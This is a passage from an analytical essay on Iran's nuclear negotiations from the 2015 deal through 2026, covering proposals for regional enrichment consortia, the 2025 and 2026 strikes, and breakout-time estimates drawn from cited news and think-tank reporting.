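The absence of an attack between 2015 and 2018 is weak evidence that the deal prevented one, because Israel had not attacked before the deal either. American governments and Israel's own security chiefs had held Netanyahu back for years, according to Michigan Public's *Israel was once deterred from striking Iran* (2025). All Israel News quotes Ron Dermer, one of Netanyahu's closest advisers, as later saying that Netanyahu would have struck fifteen years earlier if he had had an American president's powers. The deal probably reinforced restraint that already existed.

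In July 2025, a month after the first war, Dermer said that the attack would not have happened without Netanyahu's opposition to the deal in 2015, because Donald Trump would not otherwise have withdrawn from it (Jewish Insider, 2025). Dermer was claiming credit for his own side, and other things had changed by 2025, including Israel's war with Iran's allies after October 2023. Still, he and Obama agreed that the deal stood in the way of an attack, even though they disagreed about whether that was good.

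In terms of the earlier model, the deal lowered the chance of a bomb and gave Israel more time to respond to a breakout. It also made a strike more damaging diplomatically, because six powers had endorsed Iran's remaining plant, although none of them owned any of it.

### The critics' case

Critics objected most to the expiry dates. Dermer, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, compared the deal to "cruise control heading over a cliff" in a conversation at the Hudson Institute. Even if Iran complied fully, the limits on its uranium stock and level of enrichment would expire by 2031. Before then, with the stock limit still in force, Iran could have cut its breakout time to between two and a half and three and a half months by reinstalling its 19,000 old centrifuges after January 2026.

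Obama replied that the ban on an Iranian bomb and on weapons-related research was permanent (DW, *Obama hails diplomacy in Iran deal defense*, 2015). Monitoring of ore and centrifuge parts would also outlast the other limits. Iran could not have expanded quickly when the ten-year cap ended, because the annex limited production of its two most advanced centrifuge models to 200 a year each. These are fair points about detection, but a permanent promise does not lengthen breakout time. For this reason, the Princeton group wanted multinational ownership to replace the limits when they expired.

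As the deal's expiry dates approached, Israel's generals found them harder to accept. In January 2021 Eisenkot's successor, Aviv Kochavi, called a return to the deal "bad and wrong", in remarks quoted by TRENDS Research. According to Israel National News, he asked American officials to extend the deal beyond 2030 and told them that Israel would not rule out a strike even if the powers restored it. By then Iran had resumed much of its programme, so the dates were not his only concern.

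The second complaint was that the deal let Iran enrich uranium at all. Another Hudson Institute analysis describes this as the deal's greatest flaw, on the grounds that Iran had no civilian need for enrichment. Supporters could answer, as Luers, Pickering and Walsh had, that demands for zero enrichment had not stopped Iran from adding centrifuges.

Annex I did not limit missiles either, though it banned several kinds of work on warheads. A missile is much less dangerous without a nuclear warhead, so leaving missiles out did not defeat the deal's main purpose. But Israel also worried about conventional attack, and Eisenkot expected Iran to spend part of its sanctions relief on groups such as Hezbollah. He estimated that Hezbollah already received $800 million to $1 billion a year.

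### The American withdrawal

Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, hoping to force Iran into wider concessions. Israel's military leaders assumed the pressure would work and did not immediately rebuild their strike plans. Iran began abandoning the deal's limits in 2019. In January 2021 Israel's army chief, Aviv Kochavi, ordered new operational plans against Iran's nuclear programme, according to AFP's *Israel army chief orders plans to counter Iran* (2021). Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent that April.

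By June 2025 Iran held almost fifty times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, and had enriched some of it far beyond the permitted level. Moshe Ya'alon, Netanyahu's defence minister at the time of the deal, called the US withdrawal from it "a historic mistake", according to New Lines Magazine. He had wanted a very different agreement but thought leaving this one had made matters worse.

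The withdrawal gave Iran good reason to discount any later American promise, since one president had lifted sanctions and the next had restored them while Iran was still in the deal. After that, Iran would be foolish to give up its centrifuges and uranium for benefits that a new administration could cancel. The parties had agreed to store Iran's surplus centrifuges at Natanz rather than destroy them, which made it easier for Iran to expand enrichment again. Iran's opponents could reasonably conclude that any future deal should require moving the centrifuges out of the country.

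A foreign partner in an enrichment plant would face the same risk of reversal. A company might invest after Washington promised not to penalise it, then lose that protection after the next American election. TVEL's exemption at Fordow ended less than three years after its work there began, while a commercial enrichment plant would have to run for decades.

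## The regional consortium proposals of 2025

The United States and Iran opened new nuclear talks on 12 April 2025, with Oman as mediator. Donald Trump, who had left the 2015 deal in his first term, had written to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and set a 60-day deadline for a new one. His envoy, Steve Witkoff, first suggested that Iran could keep a small enrichment programme under strict monitoring, according to the Arms Control Association's *Zero Enrichment*. He then said Iran would have to stop all enrichment and close its plants at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Iran refused. By the end of May each government had proposed a different jointly owned plant to resolve the dispute.

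### Iran's version

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, proposed an enrichment consortium to Witkoff in Oman on 11 May, during the fourth round of talks. The Iranian newspaper Khorasan was the first to report the proposal, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. The fullest account is by Fassihi, a New York Times reporter who spoke to four unnamed Iranian officials.

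Under the plan, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would form a permanent joint venture with American investment. Iran would enrich uranium to a low level, perhaps the 3.67 percent allowed by the 2015 nuclear deal, and ship it to its Arab partners for civilian use. Representatives of the partner countries, possibly including Americans, would stay at the plant.

The plan had no expiry date. This addressed the main complaint about the 2015 deal and would have let Trump claim a better bargain than Barack Obama's, but it would also have made enrichment in Iran permanent. Iran International reported that Senator Tom Cotton dismissed the plan as probably insincere, arguing that a country with any centrifuges can enrich uranium to weapons grade.

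The plan resembled President Ahmadinejad's 2005 offer, with Arab neighbours added as partners. Fassihi describes foreigners watching the plant but does not mention them running it or having the power to shut it down. They could not have prevented a breakout, but they could have warned their governments of one, which would have been valuable after Iran removed the inspectors' cameras in 2022.

Iran saw the plan as a concession because its neighbours would gain access to its nuclear know-how. They would also have a reason to defend Iran's enrichment, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran proposes partnership with UAE, KSA to enrich uranium* (2025), which draws on a report in The Guardian. The plan also drew suspicion within Iran, where Farhikhtegan, a newspaper affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, asked whether it was "a service or treason".

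### The American version

Iran asked Witkoff to put his position in writing, and on 31 May Oman's foreign minister, Badr al-Busaidi, took the American proposal to Tehran. The proposal adopted an Omani idea for a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for civilian use under IAEA and US monitoring, according to Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer*.

Early reports, such as Semafor's *US sends Iran first nuclear deal proposal*, said that Iran would have to stop enriching. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Iran could continue for a time. Its two unnamed sources gave these terms:

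- Iran would build no new enrichment plants and would halt new research and development on centrifuges.
- Its underground plants would stop operating for an agreed period.
- Its above-ground plants could enrich to 3 percent, also for an agreed period.
- It would dismantle its critical infrastructure for converting and processing uranium.
- It would immediately approve the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access.
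- It would get sanctions relief only after showing "real commitment", to the satisfaction of the United States and the IAEA.

*US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) describes the later stages of the US proposal, relying on unnamed Iranian and European officials. The United States would help Iran obtain power reactors and would negotiate the construction of enrichment plants managed by the consortium. Once Iran began to receive any of these benefits, it would have to stop all enrichment in the country.

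It was unclear what would count as a benefit. A contract to build a reactor might, as might the first delivery of fuel, which could come many years later. The Arms Control Association describes a more gradual change, with Iran phasing out enrichment as the consortium took shape.

The White House did not deny the details, and its press secretary called the proposal "detailed and acceptable". But on 2 June Trump wrote that the United States would not allow any enrichment. Unless he meant only the final stage, this contradicted the proposal's interim stage, which allowed some enrichment.

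Accounts also differ on the interim enrichment limit. The Soufan Center's *Iran Holds Fast in Talks with U.S* (2025) puts it at 4 percent. The difference matters for reactor fuel, because Bushehr uses uranium enriched to 3.5 percent, but it matters less for breakout time. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would need about 108 days to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from 3 percent uranium and about 91 days from 4 percent, with tails of 0.711 percent in both cases. Starting from Iran's 60 percent stock, it would need four days. The Soufan Center reports that Iran would have had to dilute that stock or send it abroad, probably to Russia, but Axios' sources did not list such a term.

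The demand that Iran dismantle its uranium conversion facilities was stricter than the American position in 2006, when George W. Bush backed a Russian plan that let Iran convert its own uranium. Without conversion, Iran could have run its centrifuges only on uranium gas it already had or bought abroad.

The table compares the two proposals. Neither government published a text, so nearly all of the table's information comes from unnamed officials. Asterisks mark the two positions that a named official stated in public.

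| Term | Iran's version, 11 May | American version, 31 May |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Iran* | Undefined, but Washington wanted it outside Iran |
| Owners | Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, with American investment | Possibly Iran, the United States, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Turkey |
| Operator | Iran, with foreign representatives on site | The consortium, monitored by the IAEA and the United States |
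| Enrichment level | Low, perhaps 3.67 percent | 3 percent in Iran at first (4 percent in one account) |
| Duration | Permanent | Enrichment in Iran ends* once benefits begin; length of the interim undecided |
| Sanctions relief | Removal of all sanctions | After Iran shows commitment; sanctions not specified |
| Existing plants | Enrichment continues in Iran | Underground plants idle, above-ground plants limited, conversion dismantled |

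### The dispute over location

"Consortium" describes who owns a plant, but Iran and the United States had made public promises about where enrichment could take place. Axios' *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says* reported that the American proposal left the plant's location unclear. Iran could therefore treat the consortium as partners joining its own programme, while the United States could treat it as a replacement for that programme.

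Axios described how both sides might have claimed success if the consortium's plant were in Iran. Washington could say that Iran was not enriching uranium, since the consortium oversaw the work, while Iran could say that enrichment continued on its soil. But American officials wanted the plant elsewhere, and a senior Iranian official told Axios that a consortium outside Iran was "doomed to fail". Esmail Baghaei, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, said a consortium could not replace enrichment in Iran.

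Omani and Saudi officials discussed putting the plant on an island in the Persian Gulf, although the American text did not mention this. Iranian negotiators planned to ask for one of Iran's own islands, perhaps Kish or Qeshm, according to Fassihi and colleagues. *Island vibes?* (Sinaiee, 2025) cites an Israeli newspaper's suggestion of Greater Tunb, Lesser Tunb or Abu Musa. Iran has occupied these three islands since 1971, but the UAE claims them (Middle East Eye, *Saudi Arabian and Omani officials propose nuclear facilities for Iran*, 2025). Critics in Iran objected that using a disputed island would weaken their country's claim.

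Putting the plant on an island such as Kish or Abu Musa might have solved the problem of wording, but Iranian forces could have seized it there much as they could on the mainland. The plant would at least have been easier to watch than the underground one at Fordow, though it would also have been easier to bomb, which was a drawback for Iran.

Hossein Mousavian, the former Iranian negotiator, favoured a plant in Oman that Iranians would operate under IAEA supervision. Saudi Arabia would process the ore and store the enriched uranium, and the UAE would host the commercial office. This arrangement offered better protection against seizure because Iran would control neither the site nor the product. Iranian engineers would keep their work and skills, but they could also use those skills in a covert plant at home. Araghchi had also said on 3 June that giving up enrichment on Iranian soil was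 a red line.

### Khamenei's rejection

On 4 June Khamenei called the American proposal "100% against our interests" in a televised speech, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran's Khamenei rejects US nuclear deal proposal to halt uranium enrichment*. The Washington Examiner's *Ali Khamenei rejects core tenets of US proposal for nuclear deal* (2025) quotes him as saying that a nuclear industry without enrichment was useless because Iran would depend on others for fuel. Iranian officials had reached the same conclusion from their dispute with Eurodif.

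Khamenei rejected the US nuclear offer but did not call off the talks, and Iran began to prepare a counterproposal. Turani (2025), in *Khamenei rebuffed US nuclear offer, not talks*, saw deep distrust in Tehran's response but no complete break with diplomacy.

Iranian officials told journalists they worried that the other members could expel Iran from the consortium and cut off its fuel. They also feared that some of the hundreds of scientists at Natanz and Fordow would leave the country if they had to wait for a new plant to open.

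The order of the steps was another problem. Iran would have had to limit enrichment and start dismantling its conversion plants before it got any sanctions relief, and the United States would have helped judge whether Iran had done enough. Because Trump had withdrawn from the 2015 deal, Iran had good reason to want relief as it made concessions.

Iran's leaders may also have thought they could wait. The Soufan Center assessed that they believed Trump would not use force unless Iran began to build a nuclear device. They still worried about an Israeli attack, but expected pressure from the Gulf states to help restrain Washington.

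### The Gulf states and Israel

Saudi Arabia supported the American talks with Iran, and its officials took part in the discussions about an island. Araghchi visited Saudi Arabia and the UAE shortly before Trump toured the region in May, probably to discuss the consortium, according to RFE/RL. None of these reports includes a promise by either government to buy a share.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE had a strong interest in avoiding a war, because Iran had missiles that could reach Gulf cities and the American bases near them. Gulf leaders warned Trump against striking Iran (Iran International, *Persian Gulf leaders warned Trump against strikes on Iran*). Once the war began, Saudi Arabia and the UAE led Arab calls for a ceasefire (The Christian Science Monitor, *In the line of fire, Arab states urge Trump to de-escalate*, 2025). Supporting a deal that might prevent an attack committed them to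 much less than owning an enrichment plant with Iran would have.

Israel had no place in either version of the consortium. Its government wanted Iran to dismantle its nuclear facilities completely, according to Ynet's *Uranium enrichment allowed under nuclear deal US has offered to Iran*. In April, Trump told Benjamin Netanyahu that the United States would not support an Israeli strike planned for May, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran, U.S. Begin Nuclear Talks*. He warned Netanyahu again in late May not to attack while the talks continued. American officials still worried that Netanyahu might act without Trump's approval.

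In The Washington Institute's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma*, Richard Nephew, a former American negotiator, and his colleague Patrick Clawson argued against a plant in Iran on grounds that did not depend on Israel's view. They advised Washington to judge any centrifuges in Iran as if Iran could later seize them, whoever owned or operated them at first. This rule is sensible for calculating breakout time, but it does not account for the warning that foreign staff could provide or the diplomatic consequences of expelling them.

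### Law, machines and money

American companies would have needed several legal changes before they could take part. US sanctions barred them from nearly all business with Iran. Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, they could export reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that had a nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington, and Congress could review each agreement. Iran had no such agreement, and Saudi Arabia had none in force. A 2015 law also gave Congress time to review any nuclear deal with Iran before the president could lift the sanctions Congress had imposed.

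The UAE promised in a 2009 agreement with the United States not to enrich uranium on its own territory. The agreement did not forbid it from owning part of a plant elsewhere. But the UAE could ask to renegotiate if Washington gave another Middle Eastern country better terms, so an American concession to Iran might have reopened the question of enrichment in the UAE.

The consortium also needed centrifuges. Outside Iran, the main owners of the technology were the United States, Russia, France, China and Urenco's member states, according to Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran's Enrichment Dilemma* (2025). Iranian machines were the quickest option because they already existed, but sharing the technology would have taught Iran's neighbours how to enrich. Foreign machines would have had to run as black boxes to keep the technology from Iran. Nephew and Clawson wanted Washington to bar Iran from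 receiving advanced centrifuges or any other foreign help with its fuel programme. They also noted that Urenco might have legal objections to others using its designs.

The reported terms included no budget or timetable. Urenco, an experienced company using proven machines, received the licence for its New Mexico plant in 2006 and started enriching there in 2010. If a Gulf plant had also taken four years from June 2025, it would have opened after Trump left office in January 2029, and Iran would then have had to give up its own enrichment under a president who had not made the deal.

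Such a plant would also have been hard to pay for out of its sales. The French centrifuge plant that replaced the Eurodif plant cost about €3 billion, though it is far larger than one needed to fuel Bushehr. Nephew and Clawson saw no clear need for new enrichment in the Middle East, because the region's nuclear programmes either already had fuel suppliers or were too undeveloped to need more fuel.

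The interim terms would therefore have governed Iran's programme for years, whatever the final plan. They dealt with the plants, centrifuges and uranium that Iran already had, while the consortium was still only a proposal.

### From the deadline to the attack

Trump's 60-day deadline, counted from the first round of talks, ended on 11 June. The next day the IAEA's governing board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted the resolution, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it.

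The IAEA board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerned undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites in Iran. The agency had concluded that these sites were part of a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully with the investigation. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb in 2025, and it expressed support for the talks between Iran and the United States. According to DW, Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for Fordow.

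The two sides expected to hold a sixth round of talks in Oman on 15 June, according to Alfa Press' *UN*. Israel attacked on 13 June, and Iran withdrew from the talks. The strikes hit nuclear facilities and scientists, but Israel had no bombs that could reach deep underground plants such as Fordow, according to CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*.

On 22 June seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The attacks stopped on 24 June.

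### What the strikes destroyed

Trump said the strikes had obliterated all three sites. A preliminary report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency found significant damage but not total destruction, according to the Manila Bulletin's *What we know about the damage done to Iran's nuclear program* (2025). Later assessments suggest that the strikes did put the known enrichment plants out of action:

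- **Natanz:** Israel badly damaged the above-ground pilot plant and the electrical substation. The IAEA judged that the underground halls were probably "severely damaged if not destroyed altogether", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S., Israel Attack Iranian Nuclear Targets*.
- **Fordow:** Israel's atomic energy commission called the plant inoperable, and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, believed its centrifuges no longer worked, according to Michigan Public's *Obliterated?* (2025).
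- **Isfahan:** The strikes hit the uranium conversion plant, several fuel facilities and the entrance to a tunnel complex.
- **Khondab:** The strikes damaged the unfinished heavy-water reactor near Arak, which contained no nuclear material.

The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The institute made this estimate from outside the plants, since Iran had not let inspectors return to any bombed site by November 2026. Thirteen other declared facilities, including the Bushehr power station and the Tehran Research Reactor, escaped damage, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency had no information on how many centrifuges Iran still had or whether it was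 making more.

American and Israeli estimates of how long the strikes delayed an Iranian bomb differ partly because they measure different things. Israeli analysts tend to ask when Iran could have a crude nuclear device, while American analysts count the time needed to test a weapon and fit it to a delivery system, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* quoted Grossi in November 2025 as saying that the strikes had delayed Iran considerably but that it could rebuild.

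### What became of the uranium

The strikes appear to have been much less effective against the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. According to the IAEA's September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Araghchi wrote to Grossi on the day Israel attacked that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of nuclear material. The agency has received no declaration showing where the uranium is.

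In February 2026 the IAEA reported for the first time that Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 60 percent in the Isfahan tunnels. The strikes hit the entrance, but the complex seemed largely unharmed, according to diplomats cited in Reuters' *IAEA* (2026). The agency and Western governments believed that much of the material remained intact, The Express Tribune (2026) reported. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic near the entrance, which could mean Iran was moving uranium but could also have had other causes.

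Grossi said in June 2026 that the widespread impression was that the stockpile had not moved, but the IAEA could not confirm this. In November the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). It also did not know the exact location of the enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan the day before the attack, or whether the plant contained uranium, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

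Iran Watch estimates that Iran could make fuel for a small nuclear arsenal in less than a month if it recovered most of its enriched uranium and some centrifuges and had set up a secret site. If it recovered little or nothing, it could need several years. A small number of surviving centrifuges might be enough. Von Hippel and Mousavian thought a single cascade could finish enriching the 60 percent stock. That cascade has 175 centrifuges, less than one percent of the number the strikes are thought to have destroyed.

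## Offers and war in 2026

In February 2026, Iranian officials again raised the idea of a regional enrichment consortium. By then, Iran's enrichment plants were out of action and a large American force was gathering nearby. In most versions, the consortium was now the last step in a longer deal, in which Iran would first stop enriching uranium for some years. The United States and Israel attacked before anyone had settled who would own the consortium's plant, and none of the terms reported since then includes a consortium.

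### UN sanctions and the military build-up

The 2015 deal let its remaining parties restore earlier UN sanctions without a vote that Russia or China could veto. Britain, France and Germany started that process in August 2025. In mid-September Iran offered to recover its near-weapons-grade uranium and dilute it in exchange for sanctions relief, according to Iran International's *Iran says Europe spurned its ‘logical’ uranium offer* (2025). The three governments refused, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

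The restored Security Council resolutions again ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and barred other states from supplying it with enrichment equipment. Any government that wanted to invest in an Iranian enrichment plant would have needed the Council to change the resolutions first.

In January 2026, Iranian security forces violently suppressed anti-government protests, and the United States began its largest military build-up in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Talks resumed in Oman on 6 February and moved to Geneva on 17 February. After the Geneva meeting, an American official said Iran would return with detailed proposals in two weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, Iran Hail Progress in Nuclear Talks After Trump Threats* (2026). Two days later Donald Trump warned that he might act within 10 to 15 days.

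### What Iran offered

Iran did not publish its proposals, and the officials who described them to journalists gave conflicting accounts.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 February that Iran might pause enrichment for up to three years and send some of its uranium to a country such as Russia. Iran had also suggested a regional consortium to make fuel plates for domestic use, according to Torre News' *Iran considering sending enriched uranium to Russia* (2026). Research reactors use fuel plates, so this consortium might have shared only a fuel factory and left the centrifuges to Iran. Three days later, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, denied having offered any suspension, according to Reuters' *US not seeking zero enrichment in talks, Iran's foreign minister says* (2026).

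On 22 February a senior Iranian official told Reuters that Iran would "seriously consider" a broader package, as Mint reported. Iran would send half of its most highly enriched uranium abroad, dilute the rest and help create a regional enrichment consortium. In return the United States would recognise Iran's right to enrich and lift economic sanctions. American companies could also invest in Iran's oil industry.

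Four Iranian officials told The New York Times that Iran would suspend most nuclear activity for three to five years and then join a regional consortium, while enriching only to 1.5 percent for medical research, according to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*. The Wall Street Journal's report on the talks of 26 February instead lists three alternatives, according to Iran Watch's *In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence*. Iran would lower its enrichment level, pause enrichment for some years, or enrich through an Arab-Iranian consortium based in Iran. But Iranian sources told The Guardian that nobody had raised a consortium.

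Officials familiar with the 26 February proposal told Davenport, of the Arms Control Association, that Iran would pause enrichment for several years, then resume it to fuel research reactors it planned to build. Iran would enrich to as much as 20 percent in up to 30 cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, but would not accumulate enriched uranium gas. Davenport does not mention a consortium.

| Account | Pause | Consortium | Highest enrichment | Existing stock |
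|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal, 17 February | Up to 3 years | Regional, for fuel plates | Not given | Some goes abroad |
| Reuters, 22 February | Not given | Regional, for enrichment | Not given | Half goes abroad, Iran dilutes the rest |
| New York Times, late February | 3 to 5 years | Regional, after the pause | 1.5 percent | Iran dilutes it in phases |
| Wall Street Journal, 26 February | Some years | Arab-Iranian, in Iran | 1.5 percent | Stays in Iran |
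| Davenport's officials, March | Several years | None mentioned | 20 percent | Iran dilutes the 60 percent uranium |

Some of the differences may reflect changes of position, since Araghchi was still preparing a draft on 22 February. Iranian officials may also have suggested a consortium in conversation without including it in the written proposal. None of the accounts names a government that had agreed to join or explains who would have run the centrifuges.

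A three-year pause would have lasted until early 2029, leaving the consortium to Trump's successor. Iran would have given up little at first, because its known enrichment plants were not working. Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in March that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since the June strikes. Still, a verified promise not to rebuild would have given the other side some assurance.

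### From 1.5 to 20 percent

A programme limited to 1.5 percent enrichment would have preserved the principle of enrichment in Iran, but neither Bushehr nor the Tehran Research Reactor could run on uranium at that level. It would also have completed more of the enrichment work needed for a bomb than the low figure suggests. With tails of 0.711 percent, a plant of 5,000 SWU a year could turn 1.5 percent uranium into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about 160 days, compared with 96 days from 3.67 percent.

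The 20 percent version would have had far more enrichment capacity than Iran's existing research reactor needed. Von Hippel and Mousavian's estimate that one cascade could enrich a bomb's worth of 60 percent uranium to weapons grade in 25 days implies a capacity of about 820 SWU a year. Thirty cascades that performed equally well would provide about 24,500 SWU a year. The Tehran reactor uses 5 to 7 kg of 20 percent uranium a year, which takes at most 270 SWU to make, a third of one cascade's annual capacity.

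The other cascades would have served reactors that did not exist yet. Davenport thinks Iran's ten-year plan for building them was probably too ambitious and the proposal was not restrictive enough as presented, but calls it an opening offer, which Iran would probably have reduced. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said that 20 percent "is a lot of enrichment" and that the negotiators had been assuming zero or something very limited.

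### What Washington demanded

American negotiators told Iran to dismantle Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan and hand over its remaining enriched uranium to the United States. They also wanted a deal with no expiry date, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by i24NEWS. Under these terms, a consortium in Iran would have had no plant, no enriched uranium and no prospect of starting later.

The American position may have been more flexible in private. Araghchi said on 20 February that the United States had not asked for zero enrichment. A senior American official told Axios that Trump was considering "small, token" enrichment that left Iran no path to a bomb, according to The Week's *Did US accept Iran's bid to maintain nuclear enrichment* (2026). Another official said Trump's options also included killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba.

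In briefings after the attack, Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said Iran was using the Tehran Research Reactor as a pretext for stockpiling uranium, since it held enough fuel for seven or eight years. Davenport replies that the IAEA had long reported this fuel and that it contained only 45.5 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent. Making a bomb requires enriching about 142 kg of such uranium further. Iran would also have had to convert the fuel back into gas, and Israel had destroyed the conversion plant in June 2025.

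Witkoff also complained that 20 percent was more than five times the limit in the 2015 deal and would "peel off two months from the enrichment cycle". Davenport cannot see how he reached the two-month figure, but Iran would save just over two months if it had 30 cascades and a sufficient stock at 20 percent. It would then need less than four days to make a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium, compared with about 72 days starting from natural uranium. But Iran was offering not to accumulate enriched gas, so the saving would apply only if it broke that promise or the limits on its stock were loose.

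### The offer of free fuel

Witkoff then offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors if it gave up enrichment. By his account, Iran called this "an assault on our dignity". He concluded that medical isotopes were an excuse and that Iran mainly wanted to enrich.

The refusal is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a government would have refused whether it wanted a path to a bomb or merely distrusted the supplier. Iran had reason for distrust after the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and the June 2025 strikes. Davenport adds that Congress could have blocked the nuclear cooperation agreement needed for American fuel, and that Witkoff gave no sign of having considered such obstacles.

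The offer also gave Iran less than Russia's 2005 proposal had. Iran would have had no share in the foreign plant and no vote in the company that ran it. The free fuel would have been of little use in the short term because the Tehran reactor already had several years' supply. Offering to deliver many years of finished fuel before Iran dismantled anything would have tested Iran's motives better, because Iran would have risked less if the promise were broken.

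### Geneva and the attack

The negotiators met in Geneva on 26 February. Badr al-Busaidi, the Omani foreign minister and mediator, reported "substantial progress" and announced technical talks for 2 March. He told CBS News that Iran had agreed to keep no stockpile of enriched uranium and so would have no material for a bomb. He overstated the effect, since an enrichment plant can start from natural uranium, but keeping the promise would have lengthened breakout time considerably.

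Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group saw it as a good sign that the Americans had not walked out when they saw Iran's proposal, according to OPB's *US and Iran hold another round of indirect nuclear talks* (2026). Trump said he was "not happy" with the talks. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed Khamenei. The attack came eleven days after the American official gave Iran two weeks to prepare detailed proposals, and two days before the scheduled technical talks. In June 2025 Israel had also attacked two days before a planned round of talks.

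Davenport blames the American side for much of the failure. She argues that Witkoff lacked the technical knowledge to judge the proposal and probably misled Trump about how serious it was. In his briefings he called Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan "industrial reactors", although none of them is a reactor, and expressed surprise that Iran made its own centrifuges. His errors make his account of the proposal unreliable, but they do not show that better negotiators would have reached an agreement. The Arms Control Association has not seen the text of the proposal, and an official told Davenport that the two sides did not discuss monitoring in detail. She accepts that further talks might have shown that their positions were irreconcilable.

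She also thinks Trump had probably decided on war before the meeting ended. If so, a better-designed consortium would not have changed the outcome that week unless it had amounted to Iran accepting all the American demands. Grossi was more cautious in March, saying that the parties had "no agreement" and were far apart on many issues, but that a deal was perhaps possible.

### From Islamabad to the June memorandum

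Iran responded to the attack by striking targets across the region, including in Gulf states, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire that began on 8 April. Vice President JD Vance led an American delegation to Islamabad on 11 April and left the next day without an agreement. Weiss (2026) reports in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* that an American plan sent to Tehran in March had called for an end to Iran's nuclear programme, and that in April the White House still described its opposition to enrichment in Iran as a "red line".

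By May Trump was willing to accept a 20-year suspension instead of a permanent ban if Iran gave a "real" guarantee. Iran offered to dilute some of its highly enriched uranium and send the rest to a third country. But it wanted a guarantee that the uranium would come back if the talks failed or Washington quit the deal, according to AFP's *Iran laid out counterproposal to US over enriched uranium* (2026). Iran had obtained a similar right of return from Turkey in 2010. Iran also refused to dismantle its nuclear facilities, the Miami Herald (2026) reported.

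Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June. Axios' *READ* (2026) contains a transcript of the text as an American official read it to reporters. Its nuclear terms were short:

- Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons.
- The parties would agree on what to do with the enriched uranium, at minimum diluting it on site under IAEA supervision.
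- They would discuss enrichment and Iran's other nuclear needs as part of a final deal, due within 60 days unless both sides extended the talks.
- Until then Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region.

The memorandum did not mention a consortium, though the negotiators could have added one under Iran's "nuclear needs". *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* (Davenport, 2026), written from outside the talks, recommended using a suspension to explore regional or multilateral fuel production.

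Diluting Iran's uranium would have lengthened breakout time even if none of it left the country. Mixing the 440.9 kg at 60 percent with natural uranium would produce about 6,100 kg at 5 percent. That would still be enough feed for eleven bombs, but each would take about 1,077 SWU of further enrichment instead of 56. A single surviving cascade of 820 SWU a year would need about sixteen months to enrich enough uranium for the first bomb, compared with 25 days if it started with the undiluted uranium.

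The promise to leave the nuclear programme unchanged was harder to assess, because inspectors did not know what Iran still had. After talks in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June, Vance said the parties would discuss inspections that week. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said there was no plan for access to the bombed sites or the nuclear material before a final agreement, according to *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026). The two sides also disagreed about whether the diluted uranium would eventually leave Iran and how long the suspension would last. Trump had by then mentioned 15 years, while Iran wanted fewer.

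The dispute over Hormuz ended the truce before negotiators could settle these points. In late June the United States accused Iran of attacking ships with drones and struck Iranian targets. Talks in Doha ended on 1 July with an agreement to meet again after Khamenei's funeral, according to Radio Pakistan's *Qatari, Pakistani mediators conclude separate meetings with US, Iranian negotiators in Doha* (2026). Fighting resumed on 8 July.

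### The exchanges of late 2026

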